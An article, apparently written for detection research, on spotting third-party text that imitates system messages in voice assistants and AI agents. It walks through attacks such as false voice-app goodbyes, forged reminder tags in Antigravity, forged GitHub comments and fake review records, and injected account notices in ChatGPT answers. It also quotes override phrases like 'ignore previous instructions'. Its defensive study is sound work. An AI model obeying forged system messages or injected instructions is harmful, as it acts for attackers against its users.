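# Detecting injected text that imitates system messages in conversational systems

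## System messages, third-party text and what a detector decides

A conversational system is software that people use by talking or typing to it, such as a voice assistant in a smart speaker, a chatbot, or an AI agent (a language model that calls other programs to carry out a task). The system produces some messages in its own name, such as an announcement that an app has closed, a safety notice, or a reminder of a rule to its own language model. It also carries much text that neither the user nor the system's operator wrote, such as an app's reply, a web page or an email. This third-party content often reaches the user or the model in the same voice, window or string of text as the system's own messages. Anyone who controls a piece of it can try to word it so that it passes for a system message. A detector of such imitations takes a piece of third-party text and decides whether to raise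 an alarm.

### Two ways in for outside text

The older route uses voice apps. *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2018) describes how it worked on Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant. A third-party app (a "skill" on Alexa) runs as a web service on its developer's own server. When the user speaks, the smart speaker sends the recording to Amazon's or Google's cloud, which turns it into text, works out which app the user wants and forwards the text to that app's server. The server returns a written reply, which the cloud converts to speech for the speaker to play. The developer may also attach audio files. The user therefore hears the assistant and the app through the same loudspeaker. Google gave its assistant a distinct accent to set it apart from the apps, but Zhang and colleagues found a way to make the assistant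 speak an app developer's words in that accent.

Amazon and Google review an app before they list it, but the app runs on the developer's machine, so the developer can change its replies after the review. Catching a bad reply therefore requires checking replies as they come in.

The newer route is through tools. A language model on its own only continues text. To look something up, it writes a request to a program, and the software around the model runs that program and adds the result to the conversation as tool output. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, describes a loop in which the software appends the tool's response as a new message and calls the model again, repeating until the model ends its turn.

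OpenAI's (2025) guide to harmony, the message layout used by the gpt-oss models, shows the full text a model receives after a user has asked about the weather in San Francisco. The text is a single string that begins with a system message giving the model's identity and the date, followed by the developer's instructions with a list of available functions, and then the user's question. Next come the model's own note that it needs the weather function, its call to that function, and the result, which is sunny and 20 degrees. The string ends with a marker that opens the model's next message. The weather result is harmless here, but the string would include whatever the service returned, even a paragraph of instructions.

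### Role tags and their authority

Before the model processes this string, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives instructions, questions, fetched pages and its own earlier reasoning as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Role tags divide the stream by marking where each message starts and ends and what kind of source it has. The usual roles are system, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. OpenAI adds a developer role for the company that builds an application on its model, and keeps the system role for itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "system" for messages from the application's operator.

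The roles carry different authority. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's harmony guide ranks the roles in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The Model Spec is stricter about the lowest roles. It assigns "No Authority" to tool messages, the assistant's own earlier messages and any text that a user quotes. The model should therefore treat a command in a fetched web page as information about the page, and follow it only if someone with authority has delegated authority to that text, as a user does by asking the model to follow the installation steps in a file.

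The application, not the model, sets each message's role, so an outsider who controls a web page normally controls the words inside a tool message but not its label. But developers train the ranking of roles into the model, and the tags are tokens like any others, so a model can process a tool tag and still follow instructions in the text after it. Ye and colleagues argue that models infer the source of a text largely from how it sounds.

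Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the people it serves. Ye and colleagues define it in terms of privilege, as low-privilege content that takes on authority belonging to a higher role. The text may come through the user's channel, as when someone mimics a system prompt to get round a chatbot's rules, or through a tool. For example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address, and the agent sends it.

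Prompt injection and the imitation of system messages overlap, but either can occur without the other. An injected line can simply give an order without claiming to come from any particular source. An app that tricks a listener by sounding like the assistant imitates a system message without injecting anything into a model.

### Messages that only the system may send

A reserved system message is one that only the system may produce. For human users, a clear example is the notice that a voice app has closed. Users need this notice because a closed app should no longer receive what they say. Google Assistant marked the end of an app with a short sound, and the start of one with the words "Sure, here is", the app's name and another sound.

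Users relied on looser signs. Zhang and colleagues asked 105 Amazon Echo owners and 51 Google Home owners how they could tell that an app had stopped. Among the Echo owners, 23% relied on the assistant saying "Goodbye" or similar, 52% on its silence and 25% on the device's light. The figures for Google Home owners were 37%, 45% and 18%. An app's server can supply both a goodbye and a silence. An app that really is ending may also legitimately say "Goodbye", so the word is not strictly reserved, though a fair number of users treat it as if it were.

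Language models receive reserved messages that many users never see. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes their use in OpenDev, an open-source agent that edits and runs code from the command line. OpenDev's instructions come at the start of the conversation, and Bui consistently saw their influence fade in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls. An agent told to run the tests after every edit did so for a while and then stopped. To counter this, OpenDev uses "system reminders". After each step, the software checks for eight conditions, one of which is that the agent has declared itself finished while items remain on its to-do list. If a condition holds, the software inserts a short message immediately before the next call to the model. For the to-do list, the message names the unfinished items. The software sends this reminder at most twice,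 because an agent that receives the same reminder at every step can get stuck on it.

OpenDev sends these reminders in the user role. Bui reasons that after 40 turns one more system message is easy to overlook, whereas a user message looks like a new event that needs a response. In early experiments, the user-role reminders got noticeably better compliance. The drawback is that messages from the software now have the same role label as messages from the person typing.

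Anthropic has a similar practice in its consumer chatbot. Its *System Prompts* page publishes the instructions it gives to Claude, and the version of April 16, 2026 lists six reminders and warnings that only Anthropic sends, including a "cyber_warning" and a "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic adds the long-conversation reminder to the end of the user's own message. In the same prompt, Anthropic warns Claude that users can add tagged text there too, and that the tags "could even claim to be from Anthropic". The prompt also states that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions, so Claude can test a message by its content. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the same six names in September, so anyone who wants to forge a reminder can look up its name.

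Other designs put the reminder elsewhere. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* explains to developers how to insert a message in the system role partway through a conversation. Claude then treats the message as coming from the operator and follows it over a conflicting request from the user. Anthropic tells developers to keep web pages, retrieved documents and raw tool output out of such messages, because anything placed there acquires the operator's authority. This is compatible with Bui's finding, which concerns whether a model acts on a reminder late in a long session, while Anthropic's rule concerns which instruction wins when two conflict. By contrast, docs.rs' *reminders.rs*, a module from an open-source library for building agents, wraps reminders in tags named "system-reminder" and can append them to a tool's result, where third-party content also sits. The role tag then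 can't distinguish a real reminder from a forged one. A model that relies on the conversation alone has only the inner tags and the wording to go by, and an outsider can copy both.

An imitation of a system message can target a person or a model, and different cues fool each. Someone using a smart speaker has no role tags to check, only a voice, some words and perhaps a sound. If a false goodbye convinces her, she goes on talking in front of an open microphone. A coding agent receives role tags and can recognize message formats that most users have never seen, but if it treats a forged reminder as real, it may run a command. A sentence that no person would take for an official notice may work on a model because it has the right brackets around it, so a detector needs to measure how closely the imitation resembles a real system message to its intended target.

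### Score, threshold and the possible outcomes

Most detectors first compute a score *s* for a piece of text. The score should be higher the more the text looks like an attack. The detector then raises an alarm if *s* is greater than a threshold *t*.

The response checker that Zhang and colleagues built for voice assistants stores a list of things the assistant itself says, called templates. It compares each app reply with every template using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence). The reply's score is its highest similarity to any template, and the threshold for an alarm is 0.8. After an alarm, the assistant can check with the user before passing their next command to the app.

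A text is either an imitation or legitimate, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for a detector that has examined 100 imitations and 1,000 legitimate texts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 90 (caught) | 10 (missed attacks) | 100 |
| Legitimate text | 20 (false alarms) | 980 (correctly passed) | 1,000 |

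The detection rate is the share of imitations that set off an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of *legitimate* texts that set one off, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. This differs from the share of alarms that are false, though people often confuse the two. In the table, that share is 20 out of 110, about 18%, and it depends on both the detector and how common attacks are (the base rate).

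Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the operator raises it, and the detector now catches 70 imitations and gives 5 false alarms. It misses 20 more attacks and gives 15 fewer false alarms, but its scores and its ability to tell the two kinds of text apart haven't changed. Whether the new threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does. With the voice checker, a false alarm may mean one needless question to the user. If an agent's software responds to an alarm by withholding a file, a false alarm can halt the whole task.

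The length of the text also matters. A voice app's reply may be only a sentence or two, so the detector can score it whole. By Bui's estimate, a coding agent that opens one file may take in 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and a forged reminder might be a single line of the file. One remedy is to score each passage separately and use the highest score. But each extra passage adds another chance of a false alarm, so a 2% false alarm rate per passage can become a much higher rate per file.

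Since both rates depend on the threshold, researchers often want a figure that does not when they compare detectors. They usually choose the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if three imitations score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and four legitimate texts score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the imitation scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, all except the pair of 0.6 and 0.7. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

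A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical to use. For example, a detector might score 5% of legitimate texts above every imitation, perhaps because they are real goodbyes from honest apps, and score the rest below every imitation. Its AUROC would be 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch one imitation would also flag that entire 5%. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of legitimate texts would therefore catch no imitations.

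## What counts as imitating a system message

An imitation is third-party content whose wording, format or claimed source would lead a person or a model to mistake it for a reserved system message. Evaluators need a definition like this to sort test texts into imitations and legitimate texts before they can count missed attacks and false alarms.

The words "would lead" mean that a text counts only if it would mislead its reader, which excludes a forgery too clumsy to mislead anyone. The reader can be a coding agent, even if no human would be fooled. The content needn't be harmful in itself. For example, a false goodbye can count although it contains no order or request for a password.

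### Injected instructions that claim no source

Many prompt injections use no disguise. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of how to combine defences for AI agents, words the same attack in three ways. The "direct" version states what the attacker wants, for instance as a to-do item about sending an email. The "ignore previous" version first tells the model to discard its earlier instructions. The "system message" version formats the request to look like a message from a higher-priority source.

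Injected text imitates a system message only where its wording presents it as one. An order to ignore earlier instructions is not an imitation by itself, because it does not indicate who is speaking. A practical way to sort such texts is to remove any cues about the source, such as a tag, a heading or a sentence naming the sender. If there are none, the text is an ordinary injected instruction. If removing them leaves a bare order, the attacker has combined an imitation with an instruction.

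Injected text can both openly override the rules and imitate a system message. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a public competition in attacking agents, sorts the entries by strategy. Its example of openly overriding the rules names no sender, but it has machine-style headings that mark the start and end of an instruction block. Since format counts under the definition, the example is also an imitation.

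### Five kinds of imitation

| Kind | What the outsider supplies | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording | The system's own words or sounds, unchanged | A match with a stored message |
| Reworded message | The same notice in other words, or a new notice of a sort that only the system sends | Closeness in meaning to a stored message |
| Forged format or tag | Role labels, separators or markup like those the software puts around its own messages | Reserved symbols inside outside text |
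| Forged history or metadata | An invented earlier turn, tool result, author name or identifier | A mismatch with the software's own records |
| Plain claim of authority | A sentence saying that the text comes from the system, the developer or an administrator | The claim itself |

A text can belong to several kinds at once. The distinctions still matter because a detector that compares wording with a list of templates is suited to the top two rows of the table and may miss the others. A forged author name, for example, doesn't read like any system notice.

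Other classifications group these attacks differently. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt-injection techniques, puts all attacks that exploit the message format models learn to trust in training into a single family, which includes role labels, imitated control tokens, markup, invented conversation turns and fake tool results. For detection, it makes sense to split that family in two, because a forged tag is visible in the text, while an invented conversation turn can be well formed even though it never happened.

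### Voice apps that pretend to hand over or close

The "voice masquerading" attacks that Zhang and colleagues described in 2018 use copied and reworded messages. They depend on how Alexa and Google Assistant worked at the time. Only one app ran at once, and it received nearly everything the user said, including requests meant for the assistant. Someone who asked for her bank's app in the middle of a quiz was therefore still talking to the quiz. A malicious quiz could announce the switch, then pose as the bank and ask for her details.

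Zhang, Mi and colleagues report in *Dangerous Skills*, the 2019 version of the study, that about a quarter of the people they surveyed had tried to start one app from inside another. About half had tried to change the volume from inside an app. Neither assistant supported such switching.

On Google's device, a convincing hand-over also needed the assistant's launch phrase and sounds. The researchers recorded these and had their app play the recording, and the participants in their study didn't notice. The recording copies the assistant's wording exactly, but a detector that reads only the text of an app's reply would miss it because the words are in an audio file.

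The false goodbye relies on a field in each app reply that users never see, which determines whether the assistant ends the session. An honest app that has finished says goodbye and sets the field to end, but a malicious one says goodbye, or plays silence, and sets it to continue. Of the 156 people surveyed, 78% relied on either a goodbye or silence to judge whether an app had stopped.

Most Alexa users also could not force an app to close with the word they normally used. Alexa itself handled only "exit". It passed "stop" and "cancel" to the running app, which was supposed to shut itself down. Among the Alexa users, 91% reported saying "stop", 36% "cancel" and 14% "exit" (they could give more than one answer).

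Alexa normally waited six seconds for speech, played a follow-up prompt supplied by the app, waited another six seconds and closed the app. But the prompt could be a silent recording of up to 90 seconds, which stretched the session to at least 102 seconds. Another silent recording straight after the goodbye extended it to 192 seconds. On Google, the corresponding times were 264 and 384 seconds. If the device picked up speech in the meantime, even speech not meant for the app, the app could answer with more silence and keep listening.

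To see how often real users gave an app such openings, Zhang and colleagues published Alexa apps that resembled a popular one for sleep sounds. Of 9,582 requests, 52 (about 0.5%) were attempts to switch to another app and 485 (about 5%) were attempts to stop or cancel. Some users were so sure they could switch apps this way that they cursed Alexa when it failed. The researchers had designed their apps not to carry out the attack, so these figures measure how often users gave an attacker an opening, not how many would have believed a false reply.

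A year later, the Berlin security company Security Research Labs (SRLabs) built apps that did produce the false messages. *Smart Spies* (2019) describes one that passed the store's review as a harmless app. SRLabs then changed its welcome message to a false error saying that the app wasn't available in the user's country. After the error, the app gave the speech software characters it couldn't pronounce, which produced a long silence. The app then announced a security update for the device and asked the user to speak a password.

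For Google's device, SRLabs copied the sound that marks an app's exit but kept the session open. Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019) reports that eight of these apps got into the stores, disguised as horoscopes or random-number generators, and that Amazon and Google then blocked them. When SRLabs tested again that December, the attacks were still possible.

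The false update notice is a new message of a kind that users expect only from the device's maker, and it need not reword any particular sentence Alexa says. A template list will catch it only if someone thought to include a similar notice, whereas the possible goodbyes are fairly easy to list in advance.

### Forged tags and the Antigravity case

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) explains that many models mark message boundaries with special tokens that only the software that lays out the conversation can insert. If an outsider types the same characters into a web page, the software converts them into several ordinary tokens, so it can always tell a real boundary from a typed copy. The model may still mistake the copy for a real boundary because, as Ye and colleagues found, it infers roles partly from style. *ChatInject* (2025) exploits this weakness by placing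 whole forged role tags inside tool output.

An application that makes up its own reminder tag from ordinary text may not have even this protection.

When Google released its coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, the security blogger behind Deadbits extracted part of its system prompt within minutes (*Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs*, AI Incident Database, 2025). According to the prompt, messages inside a certain tag came from the system, not the user. The model was not to acknowledge them, "but do follow them strictly". Antigravity didn't remove copies of this tag from the web pages it fetched.

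The blogger built a page containing the tag and asked the agent to review it. The page's instructions were to display an outside link and write a new file. The agent followed them every time with the tag present and less often without it. The post doesn't give the number of attempts, so it supports the claim that the tag helped, but not an estimate of how much.

By default, the user had to accept the change to the file, but Antigravity could also run without such reviews. The order not to acknowledge tagged messages made the problem worse because it gave the model a reason not to mention the forged one.

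The tagged message on the test page only told the agent to follow any special notices on the page. The harmful order was in an untagged notice elsewhere. This complicates detector design, because a detector that scores passages one at a time would find the tag around a bland sentence and the harmful order in a passage with no tag.

Google replied the day after the report that this was "Intended Behavior" and linked to a known issue. The blogger pointed out that the linked issue was slightly different, since it concerned leaking data through image addresses, but understood why Google might treat all such attacks as one risk. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with pointing this out, Google's bug-reporting page for Antigravity listed both data theft and running code through prompt injection. So Google didn't deny the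 weakness, but treating the forged tag as just another injection leaves out what the blogger's comparison showed, that the application's own system prompt had made the attack more reliable.

### Invented history on websites

A language model normally knows what was said earlier in a conversation only from the text it receives, so an attacker can try to insert false history. In *RedVisor*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this on three small open models with no added defence. A plain injected instruction succeeded in 58–64% of cases, depending on the model. The rate rose to 71–73% when attackers inserted a made-up answer to the user's question before the instruction, as if the user's task were finished. With an invented exchange of several turns, it was 71–77%.

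The false past helped, but not much. Telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, which requires no forgery, succeeded in 65% to 71% of cases. On Llama-3-8B, it did exactly as well as the made-up answer.

A chatbot's software can make system messages much easier to forge. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 plugins that website owners use to add a chatbot to their pages. Eight of them, which ran on about 8,000 websites, had the visitor's browser send the conversation history with each new message and didn't check whether anyone had altered that history. A visitor could therefore edit the request to add things the chatbot had never said. In seven of the eight plugins, the visitor could also add messages in the system role.

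Attackers who used a forged history were three to eight times as successful at getting a chatbot to do things outside its job, such as writing computer code. The plugins' dashboards didn't show the forged messages, so the site owners would have had trouble noticing. After Kaya and colleagues reported the problem, the developers of the most widely used plugin fixed it. The second most widely used plugin began logging a warning but remained vulnerable.

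This case fits the definition of imitation poorly. The visitor who forges the message is the chatbot's user, so the message isn't strictly third-party content. It also doesn't have to resemble a system message, because the plugin passes it on in the real system role. Even a model that reads role tags perfectly will obey it.

The same study also contains the reverse case, in which text enters the system role without imitating a system message. Fifteen of the plugins could collect text from the website, including text written by customers, to inform the chatbot's answers. Seven put the collected text into the system role. In a sample of 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin, 13 chatbots could repeat details from customer reviews. If a site's plugin puts reviews into the system role, a sincere complaint about a noisy blender reaches the model with the operator's authority, and the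 fault is entirely the plugin's.

### Forged authors and tool results in agents

In July 2026, the question widened to include forged facts about messages as well as forged messages. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, begin by observing that tool output mixes data from different sources. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. An agent has reason to trust the address but not the body, yet it receives both in one block of text, separated only by punctuation and field names.

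Their definition can be put in symbols. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which always arrives inside *U*. The two kinds of attack differ in where the model behaves as though *A* had been:

- Instruction injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)
- Data injection: LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

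A successful instruction injection makes the agent drop the user's task and do the attacker's. After a successful data injection, the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information that it treats as coming from the tool.

One demonstration used GitHub comments. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended. An attacker has posted a comment whose body contains what looks like the end of that comment and the start of another under the maintainer's name. The tool that fetches the page returns this as a single comment, but the model interprets it as two and runs the command in the one that appears to come from the maintainer.

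In another demonstration, the attacker proposed a change to a project's code and included in the description a false record of the agent fetching the change and finding it harmless. The agent then approved the malicious change without looking at it. Both attacks worked on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

All three agents asked the user for permission first, but the explanation they gave was based on the same misreading, so the user saw a plausible account of a maintainer's fix or a completed review. Choi and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the problems.

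The forged punctuation didn't need to be correct to work. Some tools add a backslash before each quotation mark in outside text so that other software won't read the mark as the end of a field. Ordinary programs handle these marks correctly, but the models often read them as the end of the field anyway. Across six models, such attacks succeeded 31% to 43% of the time on data in JSON, a common format of named fields, and 33% to 100% of the time on descriptions of web pages. A detector that searches only for exact copies of the reserved punctuation would therefore miss forgeries that work.

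Calling an author's name a reserved system message stretches the term, since a name isn't a notice or a reminder. It seems justified, though, because only the tool is supposed to fill in that field, and the attack succeeds because the model treats the name as coming from the tool.

Against the best agent defences that Choi and colleagues tested, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50%. Those defences look for instructions, which a forged record may not contain.

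### Plain claims of authority

The simplest imitation is a sentence saying that the text comes from the system, an administrator or the account's owner, without copying any wording or using a tag. The evidence that this works better than other approaches is weak. In the public competition, attackers impersonated an authority or the user in 111,270 attempts and succeeded in 3.4% of them. Two other strategies, openly overriding the rules and hiding the request in legitimate-looking content, had the same success rate. The attackers chose their own strategies, so this wasn't a controlled comparison.

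*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared four framings of injected requests, with 20 attempts each. The requests succeeded 5 times in neutral wording, 12 times when framed with authority, 11 times in a helpful tone, and 15 times when they gave the model a new persona. Authority beat neutral wording, but so did the other two framings, and the samples are too small to rank those three against each other.

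These results are a problem for a definition based on effect. If a model almost never treats a bare claim of authority as genuine, then under that definition the claim isn't an imitation for that model. But a test set needs labels that hold for more than one model, so it is more practical to label such a text by the source it claims and record separately how often each model treats it as genuine.

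### A false notice inside ChatGPT's answer

An attack can also use a model to deceive a person. On May 29, 2026, the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, which describes what happened when a user asked ChatGPT to summarise a web page the researchers had prepared. ChatGPT summarised the page, then added what looked like an account notice, saying that a new device had joined the user's account and linking to an address the researchers had chosen. In a variation, the answer displayed a QR code that would take the user to the attacker's site on a phone, away from the desktop browser's protections.

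The page contained an ordinary injected instruction. It demanded that every summary follow a certain layout and claimed to override other instructions, but it didn't claim to come from OpenAI. The imitation of a system message appeared only in the answer, where the user had reason to think the notice was ChatGPT's own. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti called this "a trust boundary problem" in TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*.

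A detector could look for the instruction in the page or for the false notice in the answer. In Permiso's test, the page spelled out the notice, so comparing the text with real account notices might have caught it in the page as well as in the answer. If an attacker instead described the notice and left the model to write it, only the answer would contain its wording.

Permiso says OpenAI first replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem from the report's details. A revised version was marked as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report.

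### Hard examples

An app may say "Goodbye" and close, or say "Goodbye" and stay open. The first case is a harmless look-alike because the listener correctly concludes that the app has closed. Only the session field distinguishes the two cases, so a detector that sees only the reply must either flag both or pass both.

Silence is harder to classify because it has no wording, but a silent reply should count as an imitation when the session is still open. About half of the people Zhang and colleagues surveyed took silence as the sign that an app had stopped, so such a reply would mislead them. Comparing sentences won't detect it, but software can check for an empty reply, a silent recording or a run of unpronounceable characters. Amazon began to detect empty recordings after the researchers contacted it in February 2018.

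Whether a quotation of a reserved tag is harmless depends partly on who or what reads it. The blog post about Antigravity prints the tag and an example of the attack so that developers can understand the flaw. No human reader would mistake the example for a live message from Google, but a coding agent that opened the post would receive much the same text as it would from a malicious page. If the agent obeyed that text, the post would have had the effect of an imitation, though its author meant only to explain one. A label based on the author's purpose can therefore differ from one based on the effect.

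A customer's email about a system error is usually easier to classify. If she writes that the website showed her an error and quotes it, she is speaking as herself about something that happened to her. The email is still legitimate if she also asks for the server to be restarted. *AlignSentinel* (2026) includes broadly similar tool outputs in its data, with harmless instruction-like content that a detector could easily mistake for an attack.

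The email would become an imitation if it presented the error as coming from the agent's own software and then gave steps for the agent to take. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline* describes a web page that did this. The page's title contained what looked like a corrupted log from an automated build system, and then a recovery procedure. The agent, Antigravity, followed the procedure and leaked a secret key that the testers had planted. But the user in that test had told Antigravity to do what the page said, so the agent might have followed the same steps without the false log.

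## Similarity measures that survive rewording

A template list stores each reserved system message in a fixed wording, but an attacker can use any wording that still fools the target. A useful similarity score has to stay high when the attacker changes a few characters, swaps some words or rewrites the sentence from scratch. Exact matching tolerates the least rewording, and edit distance, local alignment and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings each tolerate progressively more. The more tolerant measures also more often give high scores to legitimate text, so the most tolerant one isn't necessarily the best choice.

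### Exact matching after normalising characters

Exact matching gives a text a score of 1 if it contains a template and 0 if it doesn't. Before comparing, the software normalises both texts to remove differences that hardly affect how they read. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that converts Unicode variants of a letter to a standard form, collapses repeated spaces, and decodes Base64 and URL encoding, two schemes for writing ordinary text as other characters. Without this step, a double space in "session ended" would prevent a match. A Cyrillic "о" looks the same as a Latin "o", but standard Unicode normalisation treats them as different letters, so the filter also needs a table of look-alikes.

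The method needs little enough computation to use on a very large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports a search of more than 1.2 billion web pages for injected instructions. Learned detectors would have needed too much computation for that many pages. Many of the 3,963 search phrases were variants of one another, such as "ignore previous instructions", "ignore all previous instructions", and the same phrase ending in "commands". The researchers then checked every match by hand.

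The length of that list points to the weakness of exact matching, which recognizes a reworded phrase only if someone has already listed it. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a set of 26 search-pattern detectors. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks in a collection of emails where most attackers gave blunt orders to override instructions. In another benchmark, of mostly paraphrased attacks, they caught 1 of 60.

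Exact matching works better on forged tags than on sentences because an attacker has less freedom to vary a tag. Attackers can still vary tags somewhat, since tags with malformed punctuation often worked on the models that Choi and colleagues tested.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Software computes it by filling in a table. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the distance between the first *i* characters of the text and the first *j* characters of the template. If either count is zero, the distance is the other count. Every other cell depends on three neighbours:

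*D*(*i*, *j*) = min[ *D*(*i*−1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j*−1) + 1, *D*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *c* ]

Here *c* is 0 if the two characters match and 1 if they don't. The last cell of the table gives the distance *D* between the full texts. Dividing *D* by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

Edit distance handles misspellings and swapped characters well. For example, the template "session ended" has 13 characters including the space, so a disguised version with a zero for the "o" is one edit away and scores 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92.

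Edit distance handles synonyms badly. If the template is "Session ended", then "Session closed" means the same thing but is four edits away and has a similarity score of 0.71. "Session extended" means nearly the opposite but is only three insertions away and scores 0.81. Any threshold low enough to catch the first will also flag the second.

Surrounding text also lowers the score. If an app puts "session ended" at the end of a 200-character reply, the other 187 characters all count as edits and the score falls below 0.1, even though the reply contains an exact copy of the phrase.

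### Local alignment

Local alignment addresses both problems by finding the best-matching stretch of two texts and giving partial credit for synonyms. Smith and Waterman published the algorithm in 1981 to find related stretches in molecular sequences that mutations had altered. Munirathinam applied it to words, giving 3 points for each pair of identical words and 2 for each pair of listed synonyms. A mismatch subtracts 1 point, as does a gap, which is a word in one text with no partner in the other.

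The calculation again fills in a table, this time with one cell for each pair of word positions:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = max[ 0, *H*(*i*−1, *j*−1) + *s*, *H*(*i*−1, *j*) − 1, *H*(*i*, *j*−1) − 1 ]

Here *s* is the score for pairing word *i* of the text with word *j* of the template. The zero lets an alignment begin anywhere, so words before the notice carry no penalty. The result is the highest value in the table, so words after the notice carry no penalty either.

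Long templates can earn more points than short ones, so the raw score needs normalising. One way is to divide it by the template's score against itself, which is 3 points per word. Munirathinam's detector raises an alarm if the normalised score is above 0.6.

Suppose the template is "a software update is ready", which scores 15 when compared with itself, and an app displays "A new system update is available". Assume the synonym table pairs "system" with "software" and "available" with "ready".

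| Text | a | new | system | update | is | available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | a | (gap) | software | update | is | ready |
| Points | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | +3 | +2 |

The total is 12 of 15, or 0.80, which triggers the alarm. Suppose instead that a weather app returns "a weather update is due". The words "a", "update" and "is" add 9 points, and pairing "weather" with "software" subtracts 1. The alignment stops before "due" because including it would subtract another point. The score is 8 of 15, or 0.53, so the reply does not trigger the alarm.

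The margin is narrow, since listing "due" as a synonym of "ready" would have given the weather report a score of 10 of 15, or 0.67, and set off a false alarm. Negation also barely lowers the alignment score. "A software update is not ready" contains every word of the template and one gap, so it scores 14 of 15.

Munirathinam's own detector compares text with 187 phrases from known attacks, not with system notices, and uses 15 groups of synonyms. Adding it to the pattern-based detectors raised the number of attacks caught in the paraphrase benchmark from 1 to 14 of 60, with no new false alarms on its 56 harmless texts. On a separate set of 339 harmless texts, chosen because they contain words typical of attacks, false alarms rose from 3 to 13 (0.9% to 3.8%). Munirathinam blames broad synonym groups, which give a high score to a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration.

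A gain from 1 to 14 still leaves 46 attacks undetected, and those attackers weren't trying to beat this detector. Munirathinam also wrote 20 attacks in the ordinary style, and the alignment detector caught 19. When Munirathinam rewrote them as an attacker who had read the synonym table would, it caught none. The test was small, and all the attacks were orders to override instructions. But the reason for the failure is general, since the detector counts a word missing from the table as a mismatch however close its meaning is.

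Someone imitating a system notice has slightly less freedom to reword it, because the new wording must still sound like the system. But English has many ordinary ways to say that an app has closed, and a hand-made table is unlikely to cover them all.

### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding replaces the hand-made table with similarities that a model has learned from examples. The embedding model turns any text into a list of numbers of fixed length, often several hundred, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two such lists, *u* and *v*, is their cosine similarity:

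cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows in space. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

To check a text *x* against templates *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, the detector computes the embedding *f* of each and takes the highest similarity, as the voice-assistant checker of Zhang and colleagues does:

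*s*(*x*) = max over *i* of cos(*f*(*x*), *f*(*t*ᵢ))

The maximum is more suitable than the average because an imitation needs to resemble only one reserved message.

Embedding models typically learn from pairs of texts that belong together, such as two wordings of the same statement. During training, the software takes a batch of pairs and computes the cosine between each text *a* and its partner *p*, and between *a* and the other texts in the batch. It then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

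loss = −log[ exp(cos(*a*, *p*)/*τ*) / Σ exp(cos(*a*, *b*)/*τ*) ]

The sum runs over every candidate *b* in the batch, including *p*, and *τ* is a small constant that controls how strongly near misses affect the model. The loss falls when the partner moves closer and the others move away. After training on enough pairs, "this skill is no longer running" can end up near "the app has closed" even though they share almost no words.

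The training pairs define what counts as similar, so models trained on different pairs score the same texts differently. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that a model trained on paraphrases won't necessarily place a question near its correct answer. Training on paraphrases is the natural choice for comparing replies with system notices.

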